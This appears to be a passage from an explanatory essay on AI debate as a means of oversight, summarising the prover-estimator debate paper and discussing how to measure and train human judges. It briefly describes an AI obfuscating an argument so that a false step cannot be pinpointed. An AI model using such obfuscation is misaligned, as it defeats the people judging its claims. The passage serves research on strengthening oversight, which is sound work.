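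*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a later theoretical paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offers a partial solution. One AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The second system no longer has to name the false claim. If one claim in a hundred is false but neither system can identify it, the second can give each claim a 99% chance of being true, and the first cannot show that these estimates are wrong.

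The proof requires the honest side to have an argument whose conclusion would survive small changes in these probabilities. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold fails this requirement, because if the steps are independent and each is 99% likely, the whole chain is only 37% likely. It isn't clear how many important truths are supported by a more robust argument.

### Measuring judges and helping them

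Planted errors and predictions are mainly ways to measure a judge. Someone has to know the right answers, so an organisation can use these tests to choose judges or decide how far to trust them, but not to settle a new question. Restating a sentence, changing a premise and questioning an opponent can help with a new question, because they may reveal a flaw nobody had noticed. These methods don't produce a score unless someone already knows what the judge should have found.

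A test of people's judgment can also train it if they learn the results. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became warier of a bad adviser only when they found out that it had been wrong. Some of the researchers in the study by Payan and colleagues also learned from the test. One was surprised that nobody had ever asked them a particular question about their work, and another, who had the lowest score on their own paper, wanted a copy of the questions to study.

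Explaining an argument back can help judges notice a gap, but it can also make them doubt things they do understand, because failing to explain one thing lowers people's confidence in others. Harsh grading may have the same effect. A participant in the greCAPTCHA experiment suspected that an unfamiliar paper had serious flaws, but after a score of 8.4 began to wonder if they had misunderstood their own field. A judge with similar doubts might withdraw a correct objection.

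An organisation that wants to both train and test judges therefore needs two separate sets of arguments. Judges can practise on one set and see what they missed, while the other stays secret. The secret set should include sound arguments that resemble the unsound ones from practice, such as one based on a well-designed screening trial, because a judge who has learned only to distrust survival figures will reject the sound arguments too.
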